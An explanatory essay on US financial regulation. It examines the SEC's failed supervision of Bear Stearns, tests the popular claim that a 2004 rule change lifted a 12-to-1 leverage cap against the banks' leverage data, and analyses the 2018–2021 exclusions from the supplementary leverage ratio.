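Bear Stearns collapsed despite passing every numerical test. Its liquidity pool grew from $7.6 billion in May 2007 to $21 billion in early March 2008, more than four times the requirement. In the week of 10 March, rumours spread and lenders stopped renewing even secured loans. By the weekend the firm had to find a buyer or file for bankruptcy. JP Morgan bought it, with financing from the Federal Reserve, for $10 a share, down from a closing price of $158 in April 2007.

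Senator Charles Grassley asked the SEC's Office of Inspector General to investigate. The office hired Albert Kyle, a finance professor, to review the monitors' memos and the firms' filings. *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) concluded that the programme had failed in its mission, but did not claim that the programme's flaws had caused Bear Stearns's collapse.

SEC monitors had already described in their memos much of what later went wrong at Bear Stearns. Before the firm joined the programme, SEC staff knew that its holdings of mortgage securities had been growing for years and sometimes exceeded its own limits. They also knew that its risk managers were short-staffed, often lacked mortgage expertise and were behind on reviewing its mortgage models. In the spring of 2006 they discussed troubles at a subsidiary that, in Kyle's view, showed exactly the kind of risk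 that became the subprime crisis. The auditors found no effort by SEC staff to make the firm cut its mortgage holdings or its leverage.

Staff also never asked the directors or chief executives of any of the five firms how much risk they were willing to take. Kyle found no sign that staff had pressed Bear Stearns to raise equity before March 2008, and the firm raised none in 2007 or 2008. He thought staff behaved as if they had no mandate to demand more capital while the Basel ratio stayed above 10%. Yet under the second part of the Basel framework, supervisors should step in early and can require more than the minimum.

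In June 2007 Bear Stearns lent money to one of its own hedge funds, which was failing, and took mortgage securities as collateral. If a borrower has nothing except its collateral, the lender bears any further fall in the collateral's value, as if it owned the securities. Kyle argued that the firm should have held at least as much capital against the loan as against the securities. He suspected that it held less, and he found no evidence that the SEC had pushed for more.

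Approvals and inspections were also lax. The SEC approved four of the five investment banks before it had finished inspecting them. It approved Bear Stearns before inspectors had sent the firm their formal letter of deficiencies. SEC staff let the firms' internal auditors review risk controls, although the rule assigned those reviews to outside accountants. In March 2007 Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, moved responsibility for inspecting the firms' parent companies to the division that ran the programme. Eighteen months later, that division had not completed any inspections.

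The auditors also criticised the SEC for not setting a leverage limit on the firms. The SEC had not removed an existing limit, since the old rule had never covered the parent companies.

### The staff's reply

The staff who ran the programme called the audit fundamentally flawed. They complained that the auditors had not interviewed the division's senior managers, or Bear Stearns managers on critical points, and that Kyle had spent only three hours with division staff before writing. They said he had relied on informal notes that never reached senior management. They also objected to specific findings, such as the criticism of Bear Stearns for pricing its assets from recent trades more than from models, since accounting standards prefer market prices when they exist.

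Another of the staff's objections to the audit weakens their own case. The auditors had written that the parent companies were required to keep a Basel ratio of at least 10%. The staff answered that the parents had no capital requirement and only had to report the ratio. If so, the SEC had reduced the broker-dealer's capital requirement in exchange for information about the parent, without setting a fixed limit on the parent's borrowing.

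Their main defence was that the crisis had been too severe for the safeguards in place. They compared the international standards to an eight-foot levee, which the SEC had raised to ten feet by adding the liquidity pool, and the crisis to a 15-foot surge. They pointed out that the crisis had also brought down the bank IndyMac and forced the government to support the insurer AIG and the mortgage company Fannie Mae, none of which was in the programme.

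Despite these complaints, the division agreed with 20 of the 23 recommendations addressed to it. It rejected the other three, including one that staff finish inspecting a firm before recommending its approval.

### Why the programme failed

Cox disagreed with his staff. He praised the audit and closed the programme on 26 September 2008, the day after the audit was dated. In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he said "voluntary regulation does not work" and that the programme had been flawed from the start because firms could leave when they liked. By then Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were the only firms in it that had neither failed nor found a buyer, and both were becoming bank holding companies. According to American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report*, the SEC would still monitor their broker-dealers and get information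 about the parent companies from the Federal Reserve.

Cox's explanation has some support, since the staff told the auditors that the firms' freedom to leave caused tension whenever the SEC wanted to impose something stricter. But leaving would have been costly for the firms. The audit also describes few demands that a firm refused and many that the SEC never made, perhaps because it feared that firms would leave. After Bear Stearns collapsed, though, the staff got the remaining firms to increase their liquidity pools under the same voluntary rules. This does not prove that the firms would have agreed in 2006, because they were frightened by then, but it suggests that the SEC had more influence than it had used.

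The levee argument is most persuasive about the speed of the run, because few supervisors anywhere had planned for lenders refusing good collateral. But Bear Stearns had begun to worry about this by November 2006. It was arranging committed secured loans and had a 60-day cash test that did not assume secured funding would always be available, while the SEC was still using a one-year test that assumed it would be. Better supervision could have closed that gap, and smaller mortgage holdings would have given lenders less reason to run, though neither would have guaranteed the firm's survival.

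Sirri was not sure that the SEC should have created the programme. He said that if it hadn't, Congress might have acted, or the firms might eventually have chosen the Federal Reserve as their supervisor. By satisfying the Europeans, the SEC may have removed the pressure for a supervisor with real legal power.

He also doubted that anyone could have acted in time. A year and a half before it collapsed, Bear Stearns had just finished its most profitable year. He thought that if someone had warned the commissioners then that its funding was unsustainable, they would have replied that it was doing fine and worked like every other investment bank. Supervisors' judgement is hardest to exercise while profits are high, which is a good reason to be wary of replacing a limit with it. A fixed leverage ratio would not have required anyone to predict the crisis. The SEC had no power to impose one on the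 parents, but it could have tried to make one a condition of the exemption, though the firms might have refused.

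## Whether the 2004 change caused investment-bank leverage to rise

The SEC's 2004 change loosened the capital calculation, and investment banks' leverage rose in the years after it, so the change could have caused part of the rise. But it did not abolish a leverage limit of about 12, as a popular account of the 2008 crisis claims, because no such limit existed.

### How the claim spread

Lee Pickard, the former SEC official who later urged a return to fixed haircuts, made the claim in a trade newspaper on 8 August 2008, five months after the run on Bear Stearns. He wrote that before 2004 a broker-dealer could owe at most about 12 times its net capital, and that in practice firms stayed well below that. He thought Bear Stearns and its rivals could not have borrowed so heavily under the old haircuts and debt limit without much more capital. On 18 September, three days after Lehman Brothers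 filed for bankruptcy, the New York Sun quoted him calling the 2004 change "the primary reason for all of the losses".

On 3 October, the New York Times reported on its front page that the SEC had exempted the banks' brokerage units from an old limit on debt, and that this had released billions of dollars for the parent companies to invest in mortgage securities and derivatives. The article also quoted Commissioner Harvey Goldschmid, who noted at the SEC's 2004 meeting that the rule covered only the biggest firms and that "if anything goes wrong, it's going to be an awfully big mess", which drew nervous laughter. In the recording of the meeting, Goldschmid then congratulates the staff on their work and votes for the rule.

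Scholars then gave specific figures. Alan Blinder, an economist and former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, wrote in January 2009 that leverage was typically 12 before the change and about 33 afterwards. The economist Joseph Stiglitz wrote that the SEC had let the ratio go from 12 to 30 or higher so that the banks could buy more mortgage securities. John Coffee, a law professor, put the old limit at 15. Later in 2009, Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff wrote in their history of financial crises that the SEC had allowed investment banks to triple their leverage.

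Blinder's leverage figures of 12 and 33 measure different things. The 12 comes from a test that compared a broker-dealer's unsecured debts with its net capital, and the largest broker-dealers had not used that test for decades. The 33 is the ratio of a whole group's assets, including those it financed with secured loans, to its equity. One group could have had both ratios on the same day, so the difference between them does not by itself show that borrowing rose.

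### Leverage before 2004

Sirri, who was still at the SEC, answered the critics in a speech to the National Economists Club in Washington on 9 April 2009, arguing mainly that "the Commission did not undo any leverage restrictions in 2004". The 12-to-1 test helped determine how much net capital a firm needed, and the SEC had not changed that calculation. No SEC test had ever limited the parent companies, and some of the riskiest business, such as dealing in derivatives and holding real estate loans, took place outside the US broker-dealers. GAO agreed three months later that neither the parents nor their broker-dealers had faced an explicit leverage limit before or after the change.

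Sirri was defending his own division, but anyone can check the history against the firms' accounts. Lehman Brothers' leverage was 39.2 at the end of 1993, and Merrill Lynch's was 35.2 at the end of 1997. In 1998 Bear Stearns reached 36.0 and Goldman Sachs 34.5, or 32.6 on figures it later adjusted. None of these four firms had a higher year-end figure between 2004 and 2007. Morgan Stanley's 33.4 in 2007, however, was its highest since at least 1993.

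The quarterly reports show even higher leverage in the 1990s. Bear Stearns had leverage of 43.5 in the second quarter of 1998, compared with a maximum of 33.5 in its quarterly reports from 2005 to early 2008. The equivalent figures for Merrill Lynch are 39.1 and 28.5.

The table gives leverage at the end of each firm's financial year. GAO calculated most of the figures from annual reports. Its firm-by-firm chart omitted Bear Stearns, so the figures for that firm come from its own accounts, converted to the same measure by adding one to the ratio of debt to equity.

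| Year-end | Bear Stearns | Goldman Sachs | Lehman Brothers | Merrill Lynch | Morgan Stanley | All five together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 36.0 | 34.5 | 28.4 | 30.9 | 22.5 | 28.6 |
| 1999 | 31.1 | 24.7 | 30.6 | 23.8 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| 2000 | 29.8 | 17.5 | 28.9 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 22.5 |
| 2001 | 33.0 | 17.1 | 29.3 | 21.8 | 23.3 | 22.8 |
| 2002 | 29.0 | 18.7 | 29.1 | 19.6 | 24.2 | 22.5 |
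| 2003 | 28.4 | 18.7 | 23.7 | 17.2 | 24.2 | 21.1 |
| 2004 | 28.5 | 21.2 | 23.9 | 21.8 | 27.5 | 24.0 |
| 2005 | 27.1 | 25.2 | 24.4 | 19.1 | 30.8 | 24.8 |
| 2006 | 28.9 | 23.4 | 26.2 | 21.6 | 31.7 | 25.8 |
| 2007 | 33.5 | 26.2 | 30.7 | 31.9 | 33.4 | 30.5 |
| Broker-dealer began using models | December 2005 | Spring 2005 | December 2005 | January 2005 | December 2005 | |

For some years, GAO's figures differ by up to two points from those in the firms' later filings. Goldman Sachs was a partnership until 1999, so its 1998 figure is the ratio of assets to partners' capital.

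As GAO pointed out, three of the four firms it charted had higher leverage in 1998 than in 2006. But by the end of 2007, Lehman Brothers and Merrill Lynch had both passed their 1998 levels, and they had last ended a year with higher leverage in 1997. Still, no leverage cap of 12 or 15 could have been working when Bear Stearns reached 36.

The finance professor Andrew Lo used the episode to warn against repeating attractive stories. In *Reading About the Financial Crisis*, a review of 21 books, Lo (2012) traced the misunderstanding to Pickard, who in the 1970s had held the same SEC post as Sirri. Lo thought it striking that well-known lawyers, economists and policy advisers had quoted the mistake as fact. In an earlier paper with Mark Mueller, he had noted that the true figures were easy to find in the firms' public filings.

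Some of those who had spread the claim later revised it. The historian Niall Ferguson wrote in 2008 that a 12-to-1 cap had existed until the SEC lifted it. In mid-2009 he reported that four of the five firms had averaged a leverage ratio of 26 between 1993 and 2002. Stiglitz acknowledged in 2010 that the ratio had been as high as 29 by 2002 and pointed readers to Sirri's speech, though the SEC's defence did not persuade him. In January 2011 the official inquiry into the crisis concluded that the supervision programme "was not solely responsible" for the rise in leverage. The same day, the economist Robert Hall told a symposium at MIT that the SEC had removed its capital requirements on investment banks in 2004, and that this was the most important regulatory failure.

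### When leverage rose

An earlier peak shows what leverage the old rule allowed, but not what leverage would have been in 2007 if that rule had stayed in place. Leverage did rise at all five firms between 2003 and 2007, from 21.1 to 30.5 for the five together. The increase would be smaller measured from any other year in the table, because leverage was at its lowest in 2003.

About a third of the increase, 2.9 points, came in 2004, before any of the broker-dealers had switched to models. Merrill Lynch switched at the start of 2005 and Goldman Sachs a few months later. The other three switched on 1 December 2005, the first day of their 2006 financial year. By then Morgan Stanley had added 6.6 of the 9.2 points it gained between 2003 and 2007.

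Each broker-dealer had to meet the old capital requirement every day until it switched to the new one. Its parent could have borrowed more in advance because it expected relief, and its accounts would not show why. But the SEC approved firms individually, so the parent would have been relying on an approval it did not yet have.

Half of the increase came in 2007, mostly because of losses. That year the five firms' assets grew by $618 billion, while their combined equity fell from $142 billion to $140 billion. According to an analyst report that GAO cites, ten large banks and securities firms wrote down more than $88 billion in the second half of the year. If the five firms' equity had grown by 18%, as it had in 2006, it would have reached $168 billion, and leverage on the same assets would have been 25.4, slightly lower than a year earlier.

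That calculation makes the 2007 figures poor evidence that firms used new regulatory freedom to borrow more. The firms were still at fault, because they lost the money on assets they had bought largely with debt and kept expanding as the losses arrived.

Securities firms also tend to borrow more in good times, whatever the rules. Suppose a firm has assets of 100 and equity of 4, so its leverage is 25. If prices rise by 1%, it has assets of 101 and equity of 5, and its leverage falls to about 20. It can then borrow 24 to buy more assets before its leverage returns to 25. Prices also tend to be calm in a boom, so its risk models produce lower estimates of risk, and its managers may be comfortable going above 25. GAO described this pattern in its review of research on leverage. Investment banks had also followed it before the 2004 change. Morgan Stanley's leverage rose from 21 to 30 between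 January 1994 and November 1996, when every broker-dealer still used fixed haircuts.

The leverage of five large commercial-bank groups barely changed between 2003 and 2007, going from 13.7 to 13.4, while the investment banks' leverage rose. But the gap between the two kinds of firm was already wide in 1998, when leverage was 14.2 at the commercial banks and 28.6 at the investment banks, so the gap is not evidence about the 2004 change. It may be evidence that leverage requirements on the parent company work, since bank holding companies had them and investment banks did not. The commercial banks' figures also leave out mortgage assets that some of them had moved to separate entities off the balance sheet.

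### Capital moving from the broker-dealer to the parent

The most careful defence of the claim is Kwak's blog post answering Lo, *What Did the SEC Really Do in 2004?* Kwak accepted that the permitted ratio had not changed, but thought Sirri's denial was true only in a narrow sense, because the SEC had changed how firms calculated net capital, the ratio's denominator. A parent could therefore withdraw the capital freed by smaller haircuts and expand its other businesses without raising new equity.

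Kwak, who co-wrote *13 Bankers*, did not claim to know the size of this effect and thought it was perhaps not that large. He objected to others taking comfort in a return to 1998 levels, because the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly failed that year. He also saw no clear mistake in Pickard's original wording, since Pickard had mentioned haircuts as well as the debt limit. But Pickard was wrong to apply the debt limit to Bear Stearns and other large firms, which used the alternative test.

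Merrill Lynch did what Kwak described. On 31 March 2005, three months after it began using models, Merrill's broker-dealer paid its parent $2 billion with the approval of the SEC and the New York Stock Exchange, $1.2 billion as a dividend and $800 million to repay a subordinated loan. It paid a further dividend of $500 million in December. Merrill told its shareholders that it had reduced its excess net capital to realise the benefits of the rule change and expected to reduce it further.

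The other firms did not report withdrawals of this kind, and the evidence on their broker-dealers is mixed. Broker-dealer equity rose from $4.2 billion in 2004 to $6.2 billion in 2007 at Goldman Sachs, and from $3.8 billion in 2005 to $4.4 billion in 2007 at Lehman Brothers. The SEC told GAO that the broker-dealers' tentative net capital stayed fairly stable or increased after they switched. But the SEC had widened the definition of tentative net capital in the same rule, so the figure could hold steady while a broker-dealer's more liquid capital fell.

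Reported net capital jumped when firms switched to the 2004 rules. At Bear Stearns it rose from $1.27 billion in November 2005 to $5.1 billion one quarter later, and at Lehman Brothers from $2.1 billion to $5.6 billion in half a year. Smaller haircuts would produce such a jump, but so would a parent putting money into its broker-dealer to clear the new $5 billion warning level, and the filings do not separate the two effects. Net capital then fell to $3.2 billion at Bear Stearns by mid-2007 and to $2.7 billion at Lehman Brothers by the end of that year. These declines might be withdrawals, but net capital at both firms had also swung widely before 2004. At Bear Stearns, for example, it fell by a third between 1999 and 2000.

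The old requirement was also far from binding. Bear Stearns's broker-dealer held 14 times its required net capital just before it switched to the new rules, and Lehman's held 7 times. Both were well above the early-warning level, which was two and a half times the minimum. Large broker-dealers told GAO in the 1990s that they kept $1 billion or more above the requirement partly because their trading partners insisted on it.

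Relaxing a requirement that a firm already meets many times over should make little difference. The 2004 change could still have mattered if trading partners judged a broker-dealer by its reported excess net capital. Smaller haircuts raise that figure without any new capital, and the parent can then remove some capital without alarming those partners. Merrill's statement to its shareholders fits this explanation, though other firms' lenders may have disregarded the new figures.

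### How much leverage the change could have added

The payments from Merrill's broker-dealer did not change the group's equity, because the money only moved from a subsidiary to its parent. They could have raised the group's leverage only if the parent used the cash to support more borrowing than it would otherwise have taken on.

At the end of 2005 the Merrill group had $35.6 billion of equity and leverage of 19.1, so its assets were about $680 billion. At that leverage, $2.5 billion supports $48 billion of assets, or 7% of the total. At Merrill's leverage two years later, 31.9, the same $2.5 billion supports $80 billion. With equity of $35.6 billion, an extra $80 billion of assets raises leverage by 2.2 points, but Merrill's leverage rose by 12.8 points between 2005 and 2007. Even if Merrill had borrowed enough to hold $50 of assets for each dollar of the $2.5 billion, its leverage would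 have risen by 3.5 points. Its leverage fell in the year of the withdrawals.

The same method gives a rough upper limit on how much the change could have raised the five firms' combined leverage. That leverage rose by 6.5 points between the end of 2004, days before the first switch, and the end of 2007. The table takes three estimates of the capital the change released, multiplies each by the 2007 leverage of 30.5, and divides by the firms' equity of $140 billion.

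| Estimate of the capital released | Amount | Assets it could support | Addition to leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill's reported withdrawals | $2.5 billion | $76 billion | 0.5 points |
| Merrill's withdrawals, plus the later falls in net capital at Bear Stearns and Lehman | $7.3 billion | $220 billion | 1.6 points |
| The SEC's forecast of the total cut in haircuts | $13 billion | $400 billion | 2.8 points |

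The largest estimate rests on several assumptions that raise it. It assigns the SEC's entire $13 billion figure, which covered 11 firms, to only five. It also assumes that every dollar leaves the broker-dealers and supports new assets at the highest leverage of the period. The $13 billion itself assumes a 40% cut in haircuts. At the 2004 meeting, SEC staff told the commissioners that the $5 billion warning level would in effect limit the cut to between 20% and 30%, which would release about $6.5 billion to $10 billion.

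A parent company also had no legal leverage limit, so if its lenders were willing, it could have borrowed to finance the extra assets without using the broker-dealer's capital. To the extent that it would have done so, the 2004 change had a smaller effect than the table suggests.

The effect could be larger for two reasons. The firms' portfolios grew after 2003, so the capital saved by using models probably grew too. Broker-dealers could also keep the released capital and buy more securities, and the size of that expansion depends on the capital charge under the models. For an ordinary mix of stocks and government bonds with an average charge of 7.2%, as in the earlier example, $13 billion would support $180 billion of securities, well under the $400 billion in the table. For thinly traded mortgage securities with a charge of 2.2%, it would support $590 billion. That would have required the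 firms to hold enormous amounts of those securities in the broker-dealer, but by Sirri's account their riskiest activities took place outside it.

SEC staff told GAO that the broker-dealers generally did not use the smaller haircuts to take larger positions of their own. Officials at one of the five firms said increasing leverage was not why the firm had joined the programme, and that market conditions and business opportunities probably explained the rise. Both the SEC and the firm had reasons to play down the effect of the change, but the arithmetic above broadly supports their accounts.

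### Riskier assets at the same leverage

The change may have affected what the investment banks owned more than how much they borrowed. For example, a firm might have $100 of assets and $4 of equity. It holds $60 of Treasury securities, which might lose 1% in a bad year, and $40 of mortgage securities, which might lose 5%. A bad year would then cost it $2.60, leaving $1.40 of equity. If the firm moves $30 from Treasury securities to mortgage securities, its leverage stays at 25, but its bad-year loss rises to $3.80, leaving only $0.20 of equity.

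Models reduced the capital a broker-dealer needed for such a move. In the earlier example of mortgage securities with no ready market, the capital charge fell from 100% of their value to 2.2%, so a dollar of capital that had supported $1 of these securities could support about $45. This is the strongest part of Pickard's argument, and high leverage in the 1990s does not refute it. A firm at 33 times leverage in 2007 may have been much more fragile than it was at 36 times in 1998 if it held worse assets.

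There is little evidence that the 2004 change caused investment-bank leverage to rise. Bear Stearns's broker-dealer, for example, might well have met the old capital requirement when the firm collapsed. The SEC estimated that the broker-dealer had more than $2 billion of excess net capital on 14 March 2008, after subtracting the charges from its models. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York financed the purchase of about $30 billion of Bear Stearns's assets, and Timothy Geithner, then the bank's president, told the Senate that all the securities among them were investment grade. The old rule deducted between 2% and 9% of the value of investment-grade debt. If the broker-dealer had held all of those assets and the full 9% had applied, the deduction would have been $2.7 billion. But an investment-grade rating does not guarantee a ready market, and the old rule deducted the full value of securities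 without one, so about $2 billion of them could have used up the whole excess.

Other assets that count towards leverage carry little market risk. SEC staff told GAO that most of the broker-dealers' leverage came from customer loans, repurchase agreements and stock lending, all backed by collateral that the firms revalued daily. On this view, growth in total assets could overstate the increase in risk. This argument addresses the risk of falling asset prices but not the risk of losing funding, and Bear Stearns collapsed because lenders stopped renewing even secured loans.

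RealClearMarkets' *The Foul Deed of the SEC in 2004* (2011) accepted that the SEC had not materially changed the capital requirements in 2004 but still blamed the agency, because the rule allowed secured lending to reach 50 times capital. That figure matches the alternative test, under which customers' debts can be 50 times a broker-dealer's net capital. The SEC set that level in 1982, so the complaint is fair about the net capital rule in general but has little to do with the 2004 change.

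### What is left of the claim

The strong claim that the SEC let investment banks double or triple their leverage by lifting a cap of 12 or 15 to 1 in 2004 is false. The cap did not apply to these firms, and four of them had higher leverage in the 1990s than in any year from 2004 to 2007.

It is plausible but unproven that the change contributed noticeably to the rise in leverage after 2004, and the effect was probably small. The released capital could explain perhaps one or two of the 6.5 points, and somewhat more only on generous assumptions. A better answer would require calculating each broker-dealer's net capital under both methods, using its positions from 2003 to 2007, and tracing any surplus to the parent. No public study appears to have compared even the broker-dealers' capital before and after the switch. One reason may be that Bear Stearns, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley filed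 their detailed capital reports with the SEC on paper.

At a minimum, the change let the largest broker-dealers hold less capital against the same positions, and at least one of them used this to send capital to its parent. The SEC forecast the lower deductions in the rule itself, and Merrill Lynch gave the rule as its reason for the withdrawals.

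## Leaving assets out of the supplementary leverage ratio, 2018 to 2021

The investment banks that survived 2008 did so inside bank holding companies, which already had a leverage limit. US regulators soon added a stricter one, the supplementary leverage ratio (SLR), which banks had to meet from January 2018. By April 2020 regulators had excluded assets from its denominator twice. The first exclusion, ordered by Congress, was permanent and applied to three banks. The second applied to all the holding companies subject to the ratio and lasted a year.

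### What the ratio counts

The formula is short:

SLR = Tier 1 capital ÷ total leverage exposure

Total leverage exposure includes everything on the balance sheet, including cash, Treasury securities and deposits at the Federal Reserve. The older Tier 1 leverage ratio counts only balance-sheet assets. The SLR adds part of the credit lines that customers have not yet drawn, an allowance for how much derivatives could gain in value, and the amounts a firm has promised to pay if certain borrowers default. A firm can subtract default protection it has bought on the same borrower if that protection lasts at least as long.

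A hypothetical holding company has $2,000 billion of assets on its balance sheet. Undrawn credit lines add $200 billion, derivatives $100 billion and promises to cover defaults another $100 billion, for a total exposure of $2,400 billion. With $132 billion of Tier 1 capital, its SLR is 5.5%, while the older measure, which counts only balance-sheet assets, gives 6.6%.

The agencies settled most of these details in September 2014, in that year's second *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2014) notice in the Federal Register. They also changed how firms calculate their averages. Firms would have used three month-end figures, so they could have shrunk their balance sheets briefly on three days a quarter. The revised rule requires them to average their balance sheets over every day, but they still use month-end figures for off-balance-sheet items.

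### Why 5% and 6%

The international minimum is 3%. In the first of the two notices, *Regulatory Capital Rules* (Federal Register, May 2014), the agencies explained that a 3% minimum would have been too low to meaningfully restrain the largest firms before the crisis. They had also just raised the risk-based requirements by more than the leverage requirements. Without a matching increase in the leverage requirements, a bank could have shifted further into assets with low risk weights before reaching a leverage limit.

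The agencies set the enhanced standard (eSLR) at more than 5% for the parent companies of the eight largest groups and 6% for their insured banks. The 5% is the 3% minimum plus a 2-point buffer, and the limits on a parent's payouts tighten as it uses up the buffer. The 6% came under separate rules meant to protect the deposit insurance fund. The agencies kept the one-point gap between parents and banks because the older leverage ratio already had the same gap, with 4% for parents and 5% for banks.

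The new standard was demanding but achievable. All eight parent companies already met 3% at the end of 2013. The agencies estimated that those below 5% needed about $22 billion more capital in total, and that the main banks below 6% needed about $38 billion. A little over a year earlier, the estimates had been $63 billion and $89 billion. The firms had until 2018 to make up the shortfall.

Banks objected that the ratio would become their binding requirement and push them towards riskier assets. They asked the agencies to leave out cash, Treasury securities and central-bank deposits. The agencies refused twice in 2014. They wrote that excluding an asset would let banks fund it entirely with debt. They conceded that when the Federal Reserve buys bonds, it creates deposits that banks have to hold, but they saw no good reason to treat those deposits differently from other safe assets. They also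 rejected a request to tie the buffer to each group's GSIB surcharge, a change the 2025 rule made.

### The custody-bank exclusion

Congress overruled part of that refusal in May 2018. Section 402 of the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act required the agencies to let custody banks leave central-bank deposits out of the SLR.

A custody bank holds securities for investment funds and other clients, settles their trades and collects their dividends. When clients sell securities in a panic, they leave the cash with the custody bank, which typically places much of it at a central bank. The bank's leverage exposure then jumps, although it has made no risky loan. This is a better argument than most for excluding those central bank deposits from the ratio, because clients decide when to deposit the cash, and turning it away would make the panic worse.

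The law covered only firms "predominantly engaged" in this business, which the agencies defined in the Federal Register as holding at least $30 of client assets in custody for every dollar of the firm's own assets. Three firms met this test: Bank of New York Mellon, State Street and Northern Trust. Their lowest ratio between 2016 and 2018 was 52, and the highest among the other large banks was 9, so 30 was roughly the midpoint. The threshold also left room for the ratio to fall in a crisis, when clients' securities lose value and their cash deposits increase the bank's own assets.

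Under a second limit, a firm can leave out its central-bank deposits only up to the amount of client deposits linked to custody or trust accounts. A firm with $100 billion at central banks and $70 billion of linked deposits can leave out only $70 billion.

Even this narrow exclusion led to calls for broader relief. Two of the six comment letters objected that it would give the three firms an advantage over other banks in the custody business, and asked the agencies to finish a 2018 proposal to lower the eSLR itself. The agencies replied that this was outside the scope of the rule, which took effect on 1 April 2020.

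### The exclusion of Treasury securities and reserves in 2020

On the same day, the Federal Reserve (2020) announced a much larger exclusion. In March, as the pandemic spread, investors had sold large amounts of Treasury securities to raise cash. The gap between dealers' buying and selling prices widened and stayed wide, even though the Federal Reserve was buying heavily.

The Federal Reserve's purchases also enlarged the banks. When a pension fund sells $10 billion of Treasury securities to the Federal Reserve, the payment arrives as a $10 billion deposit at the fund's bank, and the bank gains $10 billion of reserves, which are its own deposits at the Federal Reserve. Under a 5% leverage requirement, the bank's parent needs another $500 million of capital for a transaction in which the bank only handled the money. Businesses were also drawing on their credit lines, which enlarged bank balance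 sheets.

In a Federal Register notice, the Board let holding companies leave Treasury securities and reserves out of the SLR until 31 March 2021. Citing the emergency, the Board skipped the usual advance notice and comment period, and the exclusion took effect at once. The Board offered little evidence that the ratio was causing the trouble. It wrote that the SLR had not prevented banks from supporting the Treasury market in the past, but that large holding companies had now "cited balance sheet constraints" on their dealers.

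Before the crisis, the hypothetical holding company has $2,400 billion of exposure, of which $300 billion is Treasury securities and reserves. Customers then deposit another $300 billion, which it puts into the same two assets.

| Situation | Exposure counted | SLR | Capital needed for 5% | Spare capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crisis | $2,400 billion | 5.5% | $120 billion | $12 billion |
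| After the deposits, no exclusion | $2,700 billion | 4.9% | $135 billion | $3 billion short |
| All Treasury securities and reserves left out | $2,100 billion | 6.3% | $105 billion | $27 billion |
| Only the new $300 billion left out | $2,400 billion | 5.5% | $120 billion | $12 billion |

Without relief, the firm would face limits on dividends because it accepted deposits in a crisis. Leaving out only the new assets would have restored its original leverage ratio. The actual rule raised the ratio well above that level, because it also left out the $300 billion in assets that the firm had comfortably carried before.

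How much of the $27 billion it can use depends on its other requirements. Suppose the risk-based rules require $125 billion. The SLR requirement falls from $135 billion to $105 billion, but the binding requirement falls by only $10 billion, because the company must still hold $125 billion under the risk-based rules. For the same reason, the Board expected in its notice that the exclusion would cut the capital that holding companies needed for the SLR by about $76 billion, but their binding requirements by only about $17 billion.

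The notice also gave $1.6 trillion as the extra exposure that holding companies could take on. That is close to what $76 billion supports at 5%, so the figure probably reflects only the room under the SLR. A firm near its risk-based limit could fill that room only with low-risk-weight assets, such as loans secured by Treasury securities, which the exclusion did not cover.

The Board pointed to the Tier 1 leverage ratio as a backstop, since it still included the assets left out of the SLR. But if the hypothetical firm used all $27 billion of its spare capital under the SLR to add $540 billion of low-risk assets, its Tier 1 leverage ratio would still be about 4.6%, above the 4% minimum. When the exclusion ended, its exposure would be $3,240 billion, its SLR would be 4.1%, and it would need another $30 billion of capital.

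### The condition on dividends

The holding-company rule did not change the 6% standard for insured banks, where a group keeps its reserves. On 15 May 2020 the three agencies announced a separate exclusion for these banks. According to the Federal Register (2020), a bank that wanted the exclusion had to notify its regulator within 30 days of the rule taking effect on 1 June. From the third quarter, a bank that chose it needed approval before paying dividends, including those to its parent. Regulators would try to answer requests within 14 days, and would consider whether the bank could meet its requirements once the relief ended.

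The condition addressed the worry that banks would use the released capital to pay shareholders instead of supporting customers. For holding companies, the Board only stated that such payouts were not the rule's purpose and that it would administer the rule accordingly.

The agencies estimated that the bank-level exclusion would lower binding requirements by up to about $55 billion and make room for up to $1.2 trillion of exposure, with the maximum reached if every eligible bank chose it. Banks had to disclose their choice publicly, but the agencies made these estimates before any bank had chosen, so the estimates do not show how many did. For their paperwork estimates, the OCC assumed 21 banks would respond and the FDIC assumed seven. Later accounts often left out the assumption that every eligible bank would choose the exclusion. Senators who opposed the relief wrote that it had "resulted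 in" a $55 billion reduction and mentioned that assumption only in a footnote.

The actual effect is clearer at the holding companies. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City calculated that by 30 June 2020 the exclusion had cut the exposure of the eight GSIBs by $2.1 trillion, or 14%. Their average SLR was about 7%, and would have been 6.05% without the exclusion. Of the excluded assets, $1.1 trillion had built up since the 2017 to 2019 period, so about half of the relief applied to assets the firms already held. On those figures, excluding only that increase would have produced an average SLR of about 6.5%.

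The average GSIB would have been a full percentage point above the 5% standard without any relief. Some firms could still have been close to the limit, and firms like to keep a margin above it, but that average is hard to reconcile with the idea that the ratio was about to force the largest groups as a whole to turn deposits away.

### The fight over an extension

Banks wanted the relief to last. The Financial Services Forum (2021), which represents the largest of them, argued that many of the loans its members were making would run beyond March 2021. On 23 February it joined two other trade groups in a letter, SIFMA's *Extension of Exclusion from the Supplementary Leverage Ratio* (2021), which asked the Federal Reserve to extend the exclusion for both Treasury securities and reserves. Their best argument was that reserves were still growing even though the panic had ended. The Federal Reserve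 was still buying bonds and the government was still borrowing heavily, so the assets that had filled bank balance sheets in 2020 would keep growing.

Senators Elizabeth Warren and Sherrod Brown opposed the exclusion from the start. In June 2020 they told the regulators they were "baffled" by it, according to American Banker's *Warren and Brown urge regulators to undo recent capital change*. By February 2021 Brown chaired the Senate Banking Committee, and he and Warren called an extension "a grave error" in a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2021). Maxine Waters, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, also urged the agencies to let the relief expire.

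The senators argued, among other things, that the relief had not helped borrowers, because loans had fallen to their lowest share of bank assets in 36 years. This is weak evidence, because an inflow of deposits lowers that share even if lending stays the same. If the hypothetical firm had held $1,000 billion of loans throughout, they would have made up 50% of its assets before the deposits arrived and 43% afterwards.

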